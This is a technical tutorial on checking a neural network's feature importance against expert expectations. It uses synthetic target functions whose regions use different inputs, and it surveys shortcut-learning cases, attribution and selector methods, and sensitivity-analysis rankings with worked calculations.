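# Checking a neural network's feature importance against expert expectations with a known target function

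## What the test compares, and why accuracy is not enough

Feature importance measures how much a predictive model relies on each of its inputs. Specialists in a field usually have views about which inputs should matter, but a neural network can predict well while relying on others. On real data, it is hard to compare the network's reliance with the specialists' views fairly, because nobody knows everything the right answer depends on. A synthetic test avoids this problem by training the network on data generated from a function written by hand. The formula shows how the function uses each input, which gives a correct order of importance to check the network against. If the function also expresses what a specialist expects, the test shows whether a network trained on such data learns to rely on the inputs the specialist would choose.

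### Accurate predictions from the wrong inputs

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients.

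A rule-learning system, less accurate than the neural networks but readable, had found in one of the datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care and the care worked. But a model that used the pattern to guide admissions could have kept asthmatics from getting that care. The team assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too. They could have fixed that one fault, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they decided against the networks because they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at lower risk than they were. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that an expert could change by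 hand.

Accuracy did not reveal this, because the test patients come from the same records as the training patients and share the same patterns. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the general point that test data often share the accidental correlations of the training data, so a good score overstates how well the model will do elsewhere.

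Newer systems have the same weakness. *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, published by the University of Warwick in March 2026, describes an analysis of models that predict molecular properties of a tumour from microscope images. The analysis covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. A model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might instead pick up microsatellite instability, another tumour property that often occurs alongside them. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at patients who were alike in such a property. For certain tasks the models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, gives about 75%.

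Testing on data from elsewhere exposes some of these cases. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes one that DeGrave and colleagues published in 2021. Networks had learned to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the marker's style indicated whether an image was positive. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

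Oh and Jin explain why more testing cannot show which input a model uses. Suppose a sign of disease and the patient's position on the table both go together with the diagnosis in every population that anyone can collect. A model that uses the sign and a model that uses the position then make the same predictions on all those data, so their test results are identical. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, but no such patient turns up, so someone has to create the case on purpose. This is easy with a hand-written function, because its designer decides how the inputs vary.

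Models with similar accuracy can depend on different features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows several classifiers that all fit 300 simulated data points well, though some depend little on the first input and others depend on it heavily. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that two image classifiers, both accurate on the same task, relied on different features.

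### Features, loss and importance scores

A feature is a quantity that a model receives for each case, such as a patient's age or heart rate. The pneumonia dataset Caruana and colleagues analyse has 46 features. The label is the answer the model should give. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) writes the label as Y = f_true(X) + ε, where X is all the features together, f_true is the real relation between the features and the label, and ε is noise.

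A neural network is another function, written f̂, with many adjustable numbers called weights. It computes weighted sums of the features, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear step, and repeats this over one or more layers to produce a prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which penalizes the gap between prediction and label, for instance (y − f̂(x))². The network's risk, R(f̂) = E[L(Y, f̂(X))], is its expected loss over all the cases that could arise, and a test on held-out data estimates it. Loss and risk depend only on labels and predictions, so a network that gets the right number from the wrong feature has just as low a loss as one that uses the right feature, and nothing in ordinary training corrects it.

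A feature-importance score measures how much a feature matters. Many methods compute it by changing or removing the feature, keeping the others fixed, and recording how much the output changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines this change as e_j = f(x) − f(x∖S_j), where S_j is a feature or group of features and x∖S_j is the same case after the intervention on S_j. A method that produces such scores is called an attribution method, and sorting the features by the size of their scores gives a ranking. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows that "importance" has several meanings that can disagree, so a ranking means little unless the definition it uses is stated.

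### What an expert can supply

An expert prior is what a specialist believes, before seeing the network, about which inputs matter, where they matter and how they rank. The simplest prior is a list of relevant inputs, with all others presumed irrelevant. A more confident expert can also rank the listed inputs or estimate their importance numerically.

*Empirical learning aided by weak domain knowledge* (Al Iqbal, 2010) gives an early formal version of the numerical kind, called feature relative importance. Each feature gets a weight between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of deciding whether the weather suits outdoor play, temperature and humidity have a weight of 1.0, sky and wind 0.7, season 0.3, and date and road traffic 0. Only the ratios between weights matter, so giving every feature a 1 is equivalent to giving every feature a 0.2. Al Iqbal called this weak knowledge, in contrast to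 the rules in rule-based systems, which can often classify cases on their own, and recommended it because experts can provide it with little effort. The paper used the weights to guide training.

Al Iqbal needed a quantity inside the network that corresponded to a feature's importance, and used the average absolute size of the weights leading from the feature into the first layer. He conceded that this is not a proper measure. Multiplying a feature by ten and dividing its weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the feature's supposed importance to a tenth.

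Experts may also know the direction or shape of an effect. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, note that experts often know the shape without knowing the exact function. The kinds of effect they list are zero effect, positive or negative effect, steady increase, diminishing returns, and U- or J-shaped curves. In their example, an expert expects more calories to raise body mass index, but a network trained only on data from fit, very active runners with large appetites may learn that calories lower it.

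Ranking features by the size of their effect leaves out the direction. Doctors objected to the pneumonia model because asthma's effect went in the wrong direction, and would have accepted a model that gave asthma weight in the right one. A test that checks only asthma's rank could have passed those networks. If experts care about direction, they need to specify it so that the test can check signs as well as ranks.

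Finally, the prior can be a rule, such as "below this temperature only pressure matters", which makes the importance of one input depend on the value of another. A function with several regions can represent such a rule, but Al Iqbal's table cannot, because it has only one number per feature for the whole problem.

### The working function

The test turns the expert's rule into a target function, the hand-written function that generates the labels. A small one is enough to follow every step. It has six inputs, X1 to X6, which vary independently of one another, each uniformly between −1 and 1:

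Y = 4·X1 + X2, if X6 is below −0.5

Y = 2·X3 + X4, otherwise

When X6 is low, the label is X2 plus four times X1. Otherwise, it is X4 plus twice X3. There is no noise. X6 is the switch feature because its value decides which formula applies. Each formula applies in its own region of the input space, and the inputs it contains are that region's active set. The active set is X1 and X2 where X6 is low, and X3 and X4 elsewhere. X5 appears in neither formula. If X6 is a temperature and X1 a pressure, the first formula is close to the engineer's rule above, except that X2 also has a small role.

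Suppose X1 = 0.5, X2 = −0.2, X3 = 0.9, X4 = 0.1, X5 = 0.7 and X6 = −0.8. Since X6 is below −0.5, the label is 4 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.8, and changing X3 or X4 would not affect it. If X6 is 0.3 instead and the other inputs stay the same, the label is 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. The two labels are almost equal, although their formulas share no inputs.

Raskutti and colleagues call a feature globally null if the function does not depend on it anywhere, and locally null at a point if the function does not depend on it in some neighbourhood of that point. X5 is globally null. X1 is locally null where X6 is above −0.5, but has the largest coefficient where X6 is below −0.5. Only a quarter of the inputs fall in that second region, so whether X1 or X3 ranks higher overall depends on the definition of importance.

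### Four rankings and the comparisons between them

Four different orders of the inputs are now in play, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Ranking | What it records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Expert prior | what the specialist believes about the inputs | questions to the specialist, before training |
| True ranking | how much the target function depends on each input | calculation from the formula |
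| Learned ranking | how much the trained network in fact relies on each input | the network's weights, whatever anyone believes about them |
| Measured ranking | an estimate of the learned ranking | an attribution method |

The expert prior need not be a complete ranking, but whatever order it contains belongs in the first row. Authors use "ground truth" for both the true and the learned ranking, which causes much of the confusion. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the data-generating process from those that influence the model's prediction, and use the second as their standard even where the model relies on something spurious. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction, and notes that a positive score that describes the model only means that the feature is useful to that particular model.

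Comparing the expert prior with the true ranking shows whether the designer has encoded the prior correctly, and it requires no network or data. If the expert actually thinks that X2 matters more than X1 when X6 is low, the working function is wrong, and even a network that learned it perfectly would not match the expert's expectations.

Comparing the true ranking with the learned one shows whether training succeeded. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) suggests how the two can differ. It trained networks on synthetic functions and plotted each feature's effect on the output. When the network was accurate, the curves matched the true ones. For a less accurate network, with a root-mean-square error of 0.48, they showed the function's general shape but not its details, because the method described what the network had learned, including its errors.

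Comparing the learned ranking with the measured one tests only the attribution method. A plausible result does not show that the measurement is right. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, point out that a method may highlight a cat's ears, and a person may find this sensible, without any proof that the network used the ears. People can find the learned ranking only through some method of measurement, so they need a substitute for it in the comparison. Mamalakis and colleagues use the true ranking, and consider this fair only if the network fits the function very closely. *XAI-Units* (2025) is more cautious, warning that importance derived from synthetic data is not guaranteed to match imperfect trained networks. It therefore pairs each dataset with a handcrafted network that has perfect accuracy.

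On real data, where there is no true ranking, agreement between the measured ranking and the expert prior is weak evidence because two faults can cancel. The network may rely on the wrong input while the method fails to show it.

### The steps of the test

The procedure has a precedent in climate science. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, computed a label for every map from a known nonlinear function, trained a network on 900,000 of them and compared the output of several attribution methods with the truth. Their function is a sum with one term per grid point, which makes each point's contribution easy to read off but leaves no place for an input that counts in one region and not in another. Their purpose was to judge the attribution methods. A test against expert expectations adds the expert at the beginning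 and a decision about the network at the end:

1. Record the expert prior in writing before anyone trains a network.
2. Write a target function whose regions and active sets express it.
3. Choose a definition of importance, compute the true ranking from the function, and check it against the prior. If they disagree, correct the function.
4. Draw inputs, label them with the function, train the network and measure its error on fresh inputs, in each region separately.
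5. Apply an attribution method that follows the same definition, and so obtain the measured ranking.
6. Score the agreement between the measured and the true ranking, both overall and region by region.
7. If they disagree, find out whether the cause lies in the training or in the measurement.
8. Decide whether to retrain the network, and on what.

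## Building a target function whose regions use different inputs

The designer of the target function starts with a rule that an expert has stated in words, then turns it into formulas, decides where each formula applies and chooses how to sample the inputs. These choices determine which faults in a network the test can reveal.

### From an expert's rule to a formula

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or above. Temperature is the switch feature. The active sets can overlap, and here coffee belongs to both.

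The rule does not yet contain any coefficients. Suppose the owner adds that hot chocolate matters more than coffee on cold days, and that on warm days iced coffee matters most, then iced tea, then coffee. The designer should first put every input on the same scale, such as −1 to 1, so that the coefficients can be compared. A first attempt might then be:

Profit = 2·hot chocolate + coffee, if the temperature is below 20°C

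Profit = 3·iced coffee + 2·iced tea + coffee, otherwise

This follows the owner's order in each region but can produce a tie over the whole year. If half the days are cold, hot chocolate has a coefficient of 2 on half the days and 0 on the rest, which averages 1. Iced tea and coffee also average 1. The three would tie in an overall ranking by average coefficient, and tiny training errors would determine their order in the network. Coefficients of 3 for hot chocolate, 4 for iced coffee, 2 for iced tea and 0.5 for coffee give averages of 1.5, 2, 1 and 0.5, breaking the tie while keeping the owner's order in each region.

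The owner should also name some inputs that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the month. The network receives these along with the others, but neither formula uses them.

The designer can add random noise to the labels to make them more like real data. Noise makes inputs with small coefficients harder to learn and sets a minimum error even for a perfect network. Without noise, any error on fresh cases comes from the network, so it is easier to tell whether training succeeded.

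Finally, the designer chooses how to draw the inputs. At a real café, hot chocolate sells better in the cold, so its sales and the temperature are correlated. Drawing them independently produces some odd days, such as a heatwave with heavy sales of hot chocolate. Oh and Jin explained that someone has to create such cases on purpose to tell two models apart.

### Published designs

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) built four functions to test L2X, which picks out the most informative inputs for each case. Three use the same inputs everywhere. In the fourth, a switch feature is drawn from one of two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, and the curve determines which set of four inputs the function uses. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar introduced another such method in *INVASE*. Ellinson and colleagues test both methods and their own on six related functions, Syn1 to Syn6.

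These have eleven inputs, X1 to X11, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U) and 0 otherwise, so even a perfect model gets some labels wrong. U depends on the inputs as follows:

| Function | U | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | X1·X2 | neither input carries any information about the label on its own |
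| Syn2 | X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4 | positive and negative values have the same effect |
| Syn3 | −10·sin(0.2·X7) + abs(X8) + X9 + exp(−X10) − 2.4 | each input has an effect of a different shape |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn2 | the active inputs change, and so does their number |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | the same, with more varied shapes |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | each region has four inputs of its own |

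Ellinson and colleagues' results with two older methods show the difference a switch makes. LASSO, which here fits a weighted sum of the inputs, found none of the right inputs in Syn1, half in Syn2 and three quarters in Syn3. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, found all of them in all three. On Syn4, however, the random forests found only 67% of the right inputs, and 40% of those they listed were wrong. One ranking for the whole dataset cannot describe Syn4, because the inputs that matter depend on whether X11 is negative. A fixed list of X3, X4, X5, X6 and X11 would get the same score as the random forests. It contains exactly the right inputs when X11 is zero or more, but only one of the three that matter when X11 is negative.

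The true ranking should come from the code that generates the labels, because papers and code can differ. Ellinson and colleagues found that the first term of Syn3 is −10·sin(2·X7) in the INVASE paper but −10·sin(0.2·X7) in its code. They use the code's version, which is close to a straight line with a slope of −2 over most of the data. The printed version rises and falls with slopes of up to 20, which could make X7 look far more important. Chen and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about which bell curve goes with which inputs.

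*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses three functions with numerical labels and no noise. All inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

- **First-order** (six inputs): X1 + X2 if X6 ≤ 0, otherwise X3 + X4.
- **Second-order** (ten inputs): X1 + X2² + √|X3| if X10 ≤ 0, otherwise X4 + X5² + √|X6|.
- **Second-order with interactions** (ten inputs): the sum of two parts. One is 3√3·X1·X2 if X3 > 0, otherwise √3·X4·X5. The other is 3·X6·X7 if X8 > 0, otherwise X9·X10.

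The working function has the same layout as the first-order model, but its coefficients are unequal, so the inputs in each region can be ranked. In the first-order model, X1 and X2 have equal coefficients, as do X3 and X4, so that model can show whether a method finds the right inputs but not whether it ranks them correctly. Two popular attribution methods did poorly at finding the right inputs.

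In the second-order model, the ranking depends heavily on how importance is defined. Within the first region, X1, X2² and √|X3| all have an average absolute slope of 1, so they tie if importance is defined by average absolute slope. Their variances are 1/3, 4/45 and 1/18, so X1 ranks well above the other two if importance is defined by variance. The designer therefore needs to choose the definition before setting the coefficients.

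The interaction model has two switches, X3 and X8, which define four regions. Its other inputs act only through products, so changing X1, for example, has no effect when X2 is zero, even where X3 is positive.

### Region size and jumps at the boundary

Training minimizes the average loss over all cases, so a small region has little influence on what the network learns. In the working function, a quarter of cases fall below the boundary at −0.5. A network that used 2·X3 + X4 everywhere would leave about 69% of the label's variance unexplained, and the failure would be obvious. If the boundary were at −0.98, only 1% of cases would fall below it, and the same network would explain about 96% of the variance without using X1 or X2.

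The test measures error in each region separately. If the expert's rule concerns a rare condition, the designer can draw more cases from that region, but this also changes the overall feature ranking, which depends on how common each region is.

The regions must also cover every possible case. Ellinson and colleagues wrote a function for Californian housing data with three regions divided by longitude. As printed, one region ends at −121.5 and the next begins at −121, so houses between the two have no formula. This is probably a misprint, but a similar slip in code could leave cases without labels or give them the wrong ones.

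A jump at the boundary causes a different problem. If X1 is 1 and X2, X3 and X4 are 0, the working function drops from 4 to 0 as X6 passes −0.5. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As Amoukou and Brunel explain, such a network is a continuous function made of linear pieces. It cannot jump, so it approximates the drop with a steep slope over a narrow range of X6 values.

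Inside that band, the output can depend on the inputs of both formulas, and it depends strongly on X6. Better training can narrow the band, but the average slope for X6 stays about the same, because halving the band's width halves the number of cases in it and doubles the slope. The target function's slope for X6 is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so even an excellent network will appear to rely on X6 too much if importance is measured by average slope.

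The designer can avoid this by making the target function continuous, for instance by blending gradually from one formula to the other as X6 rises from −0.6 to −0.4. The designer can also draw few cases near the boundary, as happens with Chen and colleagues' bell curves at −3 and 3. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one case in a thousand lies within 0.1 of zero. In Syn4 to Syn6, by contrast, X11 is most likely to fall close to the boundary, and about 8% of cases lie within 0.1 of it.

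### Correlated, interacting and unused inputs

If X5 were an exact copy of X1, a network could replace 4·X1 with 4·X5, or with 2·X1 + 2·X5, and make the same predictions. The importance ranking of a network that used X5 would differ from the true ranking even if the network had learned the data perfectly. Starting with independent inputs is simplest. If the expert worries that the network will use a stand-in for the real cause, the designer can add a correlated input after deciding how to score its importance. Amoukou and Brunel argue that an input should get no importance if it neither affects the output nor depends statistically on an input that does. By that principle, X5 should get no importance in the working function, but the principle does not settle how much a correlated stand-in should get.

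Using a known formula to label real data keeps the correlations between inputs realistic. Ellinson and colleagues used the Syn functions to generate new labels for the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, with age as the switch. The other inputs included customers' bills and payments in consecutive months, which were highly correlated. On Syn4, their own method found 99% of the right inputs when the inputs were independent, but 87% with the credit-card data. The share of wrong inputs among those it selected rose from 4% to 34%.

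Anyone who examines inputs one at a time can miss an input that acts through interactions. A switch is a form of interaction because its effect depends on the other inputs. In the working function, the average label is zero on both sides of the boundary, so X6 alone does not help predict the label. Adding a constant to one formula would give X6 a direct effect. In the café example, a constant would be right if the owner thought that warm days brought in more money whatever people drank.

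Two regions can also use the same inputs in opposite directions. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function equal to X2 when X1 is zero or more and −X2 when X1 is negative. They measured importance by the squared change in output after leaving an input out. This gave X2² for both inputs in both regions, so the regions were indistinguishable until they added the signed change.

A good score means more when there are more unused inputs, because guessing is less successful and the task is harder. In Amoukou and Brunel's first-order model, each region uses two of the five inputs other than the switch, so a random choice of two would be 40% right on average. With eleven inputs, Ellinson and colleagues' method averaged 97 across the six Syn functions, on a scale where 100 means finding every right input and no wrong ones. After they added 89 noise inputs, it scored between 90 and 97 on Syn1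 to Syn3, but 66 to 77 on the three functions with a switch.

### Whether the switch feature counts as important

Experts will often regard the switch as important. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Troponin in the blood is a sign of heart injury. If it is abnormal, heart imaging helps to assess the risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is the switch that determines which test result matters, so an explanation that left it out would miss a central part of the doctors' reasoning.

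Whether the switch, X6, counts as important depends on the definition of importance. Away from the boundary, a small change in X6 has no effect on the working function, but a large enough change replaces the whole formula. Ellinson and colleagues look for the smallest set of inputs that predicts the label as well as all the inputs together. Under that definition, the switch counts in every case, because it determines which formula applies. Amoukou and Brunel leave the switch out of their scores because they think people may also see it as globally important, which could bias a comparison of local importance.

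A reasonable compromise for a test against expert expectations is to include the switch in the overall ranking but leave it out of the rankings within regions, because the formulas there do not contain it. Testers should also report separately whether the network relies on the switch, since a network that ignored it could not get both regions right.

### How learned selectors handled the switch

L2X and INVASE each train two networks together. For each case, a selector chooses inputs, and a predictor predicts the label from those inputs alone, with the rest set to zero. Good predictions improve the training score. L2X fixes the number of inputs chosen, while INVASE penalizes choosing more. The chosen inputs are supposed to be the important ones.

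Jethani and colleagues showed that this arrangement encourages the selector to leave out the switch, which they call a control-flow feature. In Syn4, suppose the selector chooses X1 and X2 when X11 is negative, and X3 to X6 otherwise. The predictor can infer which formula applies from the inputs it receives, so it does not need X11. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best solution for this kind of training leaves out the switch when the regions use distinct sets of inputs and extra inputs are penalized.

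Their experiments used 10,000 training cases and measured how often each method selected X11, which by their definition every method should always select. They also tested their own method, REAL-X, which trains the predictor separately on random sets of inputs so the selector cannot encode the prediction in its choice of inputs.

| Method | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |
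| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In theory, L2X and INVASE should never have selected X11. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selections of it to incomplete training, and L2X's to a limit on the number of inputs that left room for X11. Prediction accuracy did not reveal the selection problem, since INVASE predicted 71.3% of labels correctly on Syn4 and REAL-X 70.1%. REAL-X did make more false selections on Syn4, where 10.7% of the inputs it chose were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

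Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, use a small example to show that the choice of inputs can reveal the label. The label is the sum of two independent inputs, each 0 or 1. The selector shows the first input when both are 1, nothing when both are 0, and the second input otherwise. The predictor can then work out the label every time, although it receives only three of the eight input values across the four possible cases. They prove that a selector avoids this leakage only if the probability of each selection depends on nothing except the values of the inputs it selects.

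Ellinson and colleagues found that leakage can occur even when the regions have the same active sets. The selector can set the switch to zero throughout one region, and the predictor can learn to identify that region by the exact zero. The selector can therefore omit the switch throughout the largest region without any loss of accuracy. That region contains half of all cases in Syn4 to Syn6, and would contain three quarters in the working function. Training may not find this solution, but the results came close to it. Over 20 runs on each function, INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

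The paper's own method, also called Hide&Seek, blends each input with a random value of the same input from the data, using more of the random value when the input seems less important. This prevents the predictor from getting information from which inputs are set to zero. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch at a median rate of 100% on all three functions. Adding the switch by hand where INVASE had missed it raised the share of important inputs INVASE found from between 83% and 90% to almost 100%, so the switch accounted for nearly everything it had missed.

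In a further experiment, all the inputs were equally correlated with one another, and the correlation was increased from 0 to 0.9, with one run of each function at each level. Hide&Seek still identified the switch in at least 99.4% of cases on average, while INVASE's rate ranged from 6% to 84%.

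## Computing the true ranking

The formula shows exactly how the target function uses each input, but whether X1 or X3 ranks higher depends on the definition of importance. Amoukou and Brunel argue that the choice of definition should depend on the purpose of the analysis. The common definitions measure different things, and the working function shows how far their rankings can differ.

### Importance in one region or one case

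The simplest definition scores an input 1 in a region if it is in the active set, meaning it has a nonzero coefficient there, and 0 otherwise. This separates used inputs from unused ones but gives X1 and X2 the same score.

The coefficients themselves give a ranking of the inputs. If input i has coefficient a_i in a region, raising that input by one unit changes the output by a_i, provided the case stays in the region. Where X6 is low, X1 scores 4 and X2 scores 1, so X1 ranks above X2.

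For a single case, the tester can multiply an input's coefficient by its value to get its contribution, a_i·x_i. When X1 = 0.5, X2 = −0.2 and X6 = −0.8, the contributions are 2.0 and −0.2, which add up to the label, 1.8. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that an ideal method would give scores proportional to this product in a linear model. Amoukou and Brunel use the product's absolute value as the true importance in their experiments.

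A feature with a smaller coefficient can contribute more than one with a larger coefficient. For example, if X1 = 0.1 and X2 = 0.9, X1 contributes 0.4 and X2 contributes 0.9. X2 contributes more than X1 in one out of eight cases in the low region, and X4 contributes more than X3 in one out of four cases elsewhere.

A contribution also depends on a baseline, the value the tester compares the input with. In an example from Koenen and Wright, the label is a sum that includes an input with a coefficient of 1 and a mean of 2. This input contributes 2 on average when the baseline is zero, but nothing on average when the baseline is its own mean. Every input in the working function has a mean of zero, so the two baselines are the same. A designer who scaled the inputs from 0 to 1 instead would have to choose between them.

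### Importance over all cases

An overall ranking needs an average over the whole input space. One option is the mean absolute gradient:

M_i = E[|∂f/∂x_i|]

The mean absolute gradient is the average size of the output's change per unit change of input i. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) relates it to the older Morris method, which moves one input at a time by a fixed step and averages the resulting changes per unit of input. The original version kept the signs, so rises and falls could cancel. A later version used absolute values, and its limit as the step shrinks to zero is the mean absolute gradient.

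The other options come from sensitivity analysis, which divides the uncertainty in a model's output among its inputs. They measure uncertainty by variance. Each input of the working function has a variance of 1/3, so the label's variance is 0.25 × (16 + 1)/3 + 0.75 × (4 + 1)/3 = 2.667.

The first-order effect of input i is

F_i = Var(E[Y | X_i])

To measure the importance of an input X_i, the tester averages the label over all the other inputs for each value of X_i, then computes the variance of that average. The result is the expected drop in the label's variance from learning X_i alone.

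The total effect is

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_−i)]

where X_−i means every input except i. It is the variance that remains, on average, once all the other inputs have known values. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, link both measures to practical decisions. When inputs are independent, first-order effects show whose uncertainty is most worth reducing, and total effects show which inputs an analyst can fix without losing information.

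The two differ when inputs interact. First-order effects leave interactions out, while total effects count each interaction in full for every input involved. The Shapley effect, which comes from game theory, divides it instead:

Sh_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [Var(E[Y | X_S, X_i]) − Var(E[Y | X_S])]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. In effect, the tester reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much extra variance each one explains, and averages over every possible order. With independent inputs, this splits each interaction equally among its members. Shapley effects always add up to the variance of the output. (The better-known Shapley values divide a single prediction instead.)

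Analysts often divide these variance measures by Var(Y) to get proportions, which leaves the rankings unchanged.

### Why the order changes

The working function is simple enough to calculate every score by hand. The gradient column ignores the jump at X6 = −0.5.

| Input | Mean absolute gradient | First-order effect | Total effect | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 0.833 |
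| X2 | 0.250 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| X3 | 1.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| X4 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X6 | 0 | 0 | 1.375 | 0.688 |

X3 ranks first in three columns but third by total effect, behind X6 and X1. The rankings differ because each definition combines an input's coefficient, a, and the share of cases in which the input acts, p, in a different way. For X1 to X4, the mean absolute gradient is p·|a|, the first-order effect is p²a²/3 and the total effect is p·a²/3.

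X1 has twice the coefficient of X3 and acts in a third as many cases. Its mean absolute gradient is therefore 2 × 1/3, or two thirds, of X3's. The total effect squares the coefficient but not the share of cases, so X1's total effect is 4 × 1/3, or four thirds, of X3's. The first-order effect squares both, so X1's is 4 × 1/9, or four ninths, of X3's.

The ranking also depends on where the boundary lies. X1 outranks X3 by total effect when the low region holds more than 20% of cases, by Shapley effect above about 26%, and by mean absolute gradient and first-order effect above 33%. The low region holds 25% of cases in the working function, so X1 outranks X3 only by total effect. If the designer moved the boundary to −0.2, the low region would hold 40% of cases and X1 would outrank X3 under all four definitions.

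A small change of definition can change the ranking. Kucherenko and Iooss treat the mean absolute gradient and the mean squared gradient as equivalent for practical purposes, but in the working function the mean squared gradient is 4 for X1 and 3 for X3, which reverses their order.

### The score of the switch feature

X6 ranks first by total effect but ties with X5 for last by gradient and first-order effect. Small changes in X6 have no effect away from the boundary, and knowing X6 alone does not help to predict the label. But someone who knew every input except X6 would not know which formula applied, and that uncertainty accounts for the total effect of 1.375.

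*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) describes the same pattern in a model where two independent inputs matter only through their interaction. Each input has a first-order effect of zero, a total effect equal to the whole output variance, and a Shapley effect equal to half of it.

Kucherenko and Iooss give a theorem that guarantees a small total effect when the mean squared gradient is small. The theorem requires a differentiable function, but the working function has jumps, so a zero gradient does not show that a switch is unimportant.

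The gradient score of X6 changes abruptly if the designer removes the jump by blending the formulas over a narrow band centred on −0.5. The two formulas differ by 2.25 on average and X6 has a range of 2, so a linear blend gives X6 a mean absolute gradient of 2.25/2 = 1.125. X1 and X3 keep their scores, which puts X6 between them. A well-trained network also has a steep slope at the boundary and should give X6 a score near 1.125, so a tester who ranks by gradient should use that as the true value.

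### The ranking inside each region

Within a region, the disagreement over X1 and X3 disappears because no region's formula contains both. Where X6 is low, X1 and X2 contribute variances of 5.333 and 0.333. Elsewhere, X3 and X4 contribute variances of 1.333 and 0.333. Each formula is a sum without interactions, so the first-order, total and Shapley effects are identical within a region. X1 therefore ranks above X2, and X3 above X4, under every definition that averages over the region.

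*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses a function whose feature ranking differs between two regions, a difference that an overall average hides. The function has five inputs, with coefficients 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 when the inputs add up to more than zero, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 otherwise. The two regions are equally common, so every input has an average coefficient of 2. Ranking the inputs by this average gives a five-way tie, although each region has a strict order.

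The tester must also decide whether the calculation may move the switch out of its region. If it may not, X6, the switch in the working function, scores zero in both regions. Amoukou and Brunel's measure compares the output with its average over all values of the omitted input, including values on the other side of the boundary. In their first-order model, the switch therefore scores 1/3 in each region, the same as each active input. In the working function, X6 scores 4.125 in the low region, which ranks it between X1 and X2, and 0.458 in the other region, which ranks it between X3 and X4.

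### When there is no closed form

Few target functions are this easy to calculate by hand. For total effects, Kucherenko and Iooss give a formula that works for any function the tester can run:

T_i = ½ E[(f(x) − f(x′))²]

Here x′ is the same case as x but with a fresh random value for input i. The tester draws many such pairs and averages the squared differences. This also works when the function jumps. For example, redrawing X6 switches the formula 37.5% of the time, and the average squared gap between the formulas is 7.333, so the total effect is ½ × 0.375 × 7.333 = 1.375, as in the table.

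The tester can use finite differences to compute the target function's gradients. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses three classification tasks with 20 inputs each. For the linear task, Katakam computed exact contributions from the coefficients. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam took the true score function without its noise, moved one input at a time up and down by 0.0001, and divided the difference in output by 0.0002. Katakam then multiplied each slope by the input's value and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which gave the true importance of each input for that case.

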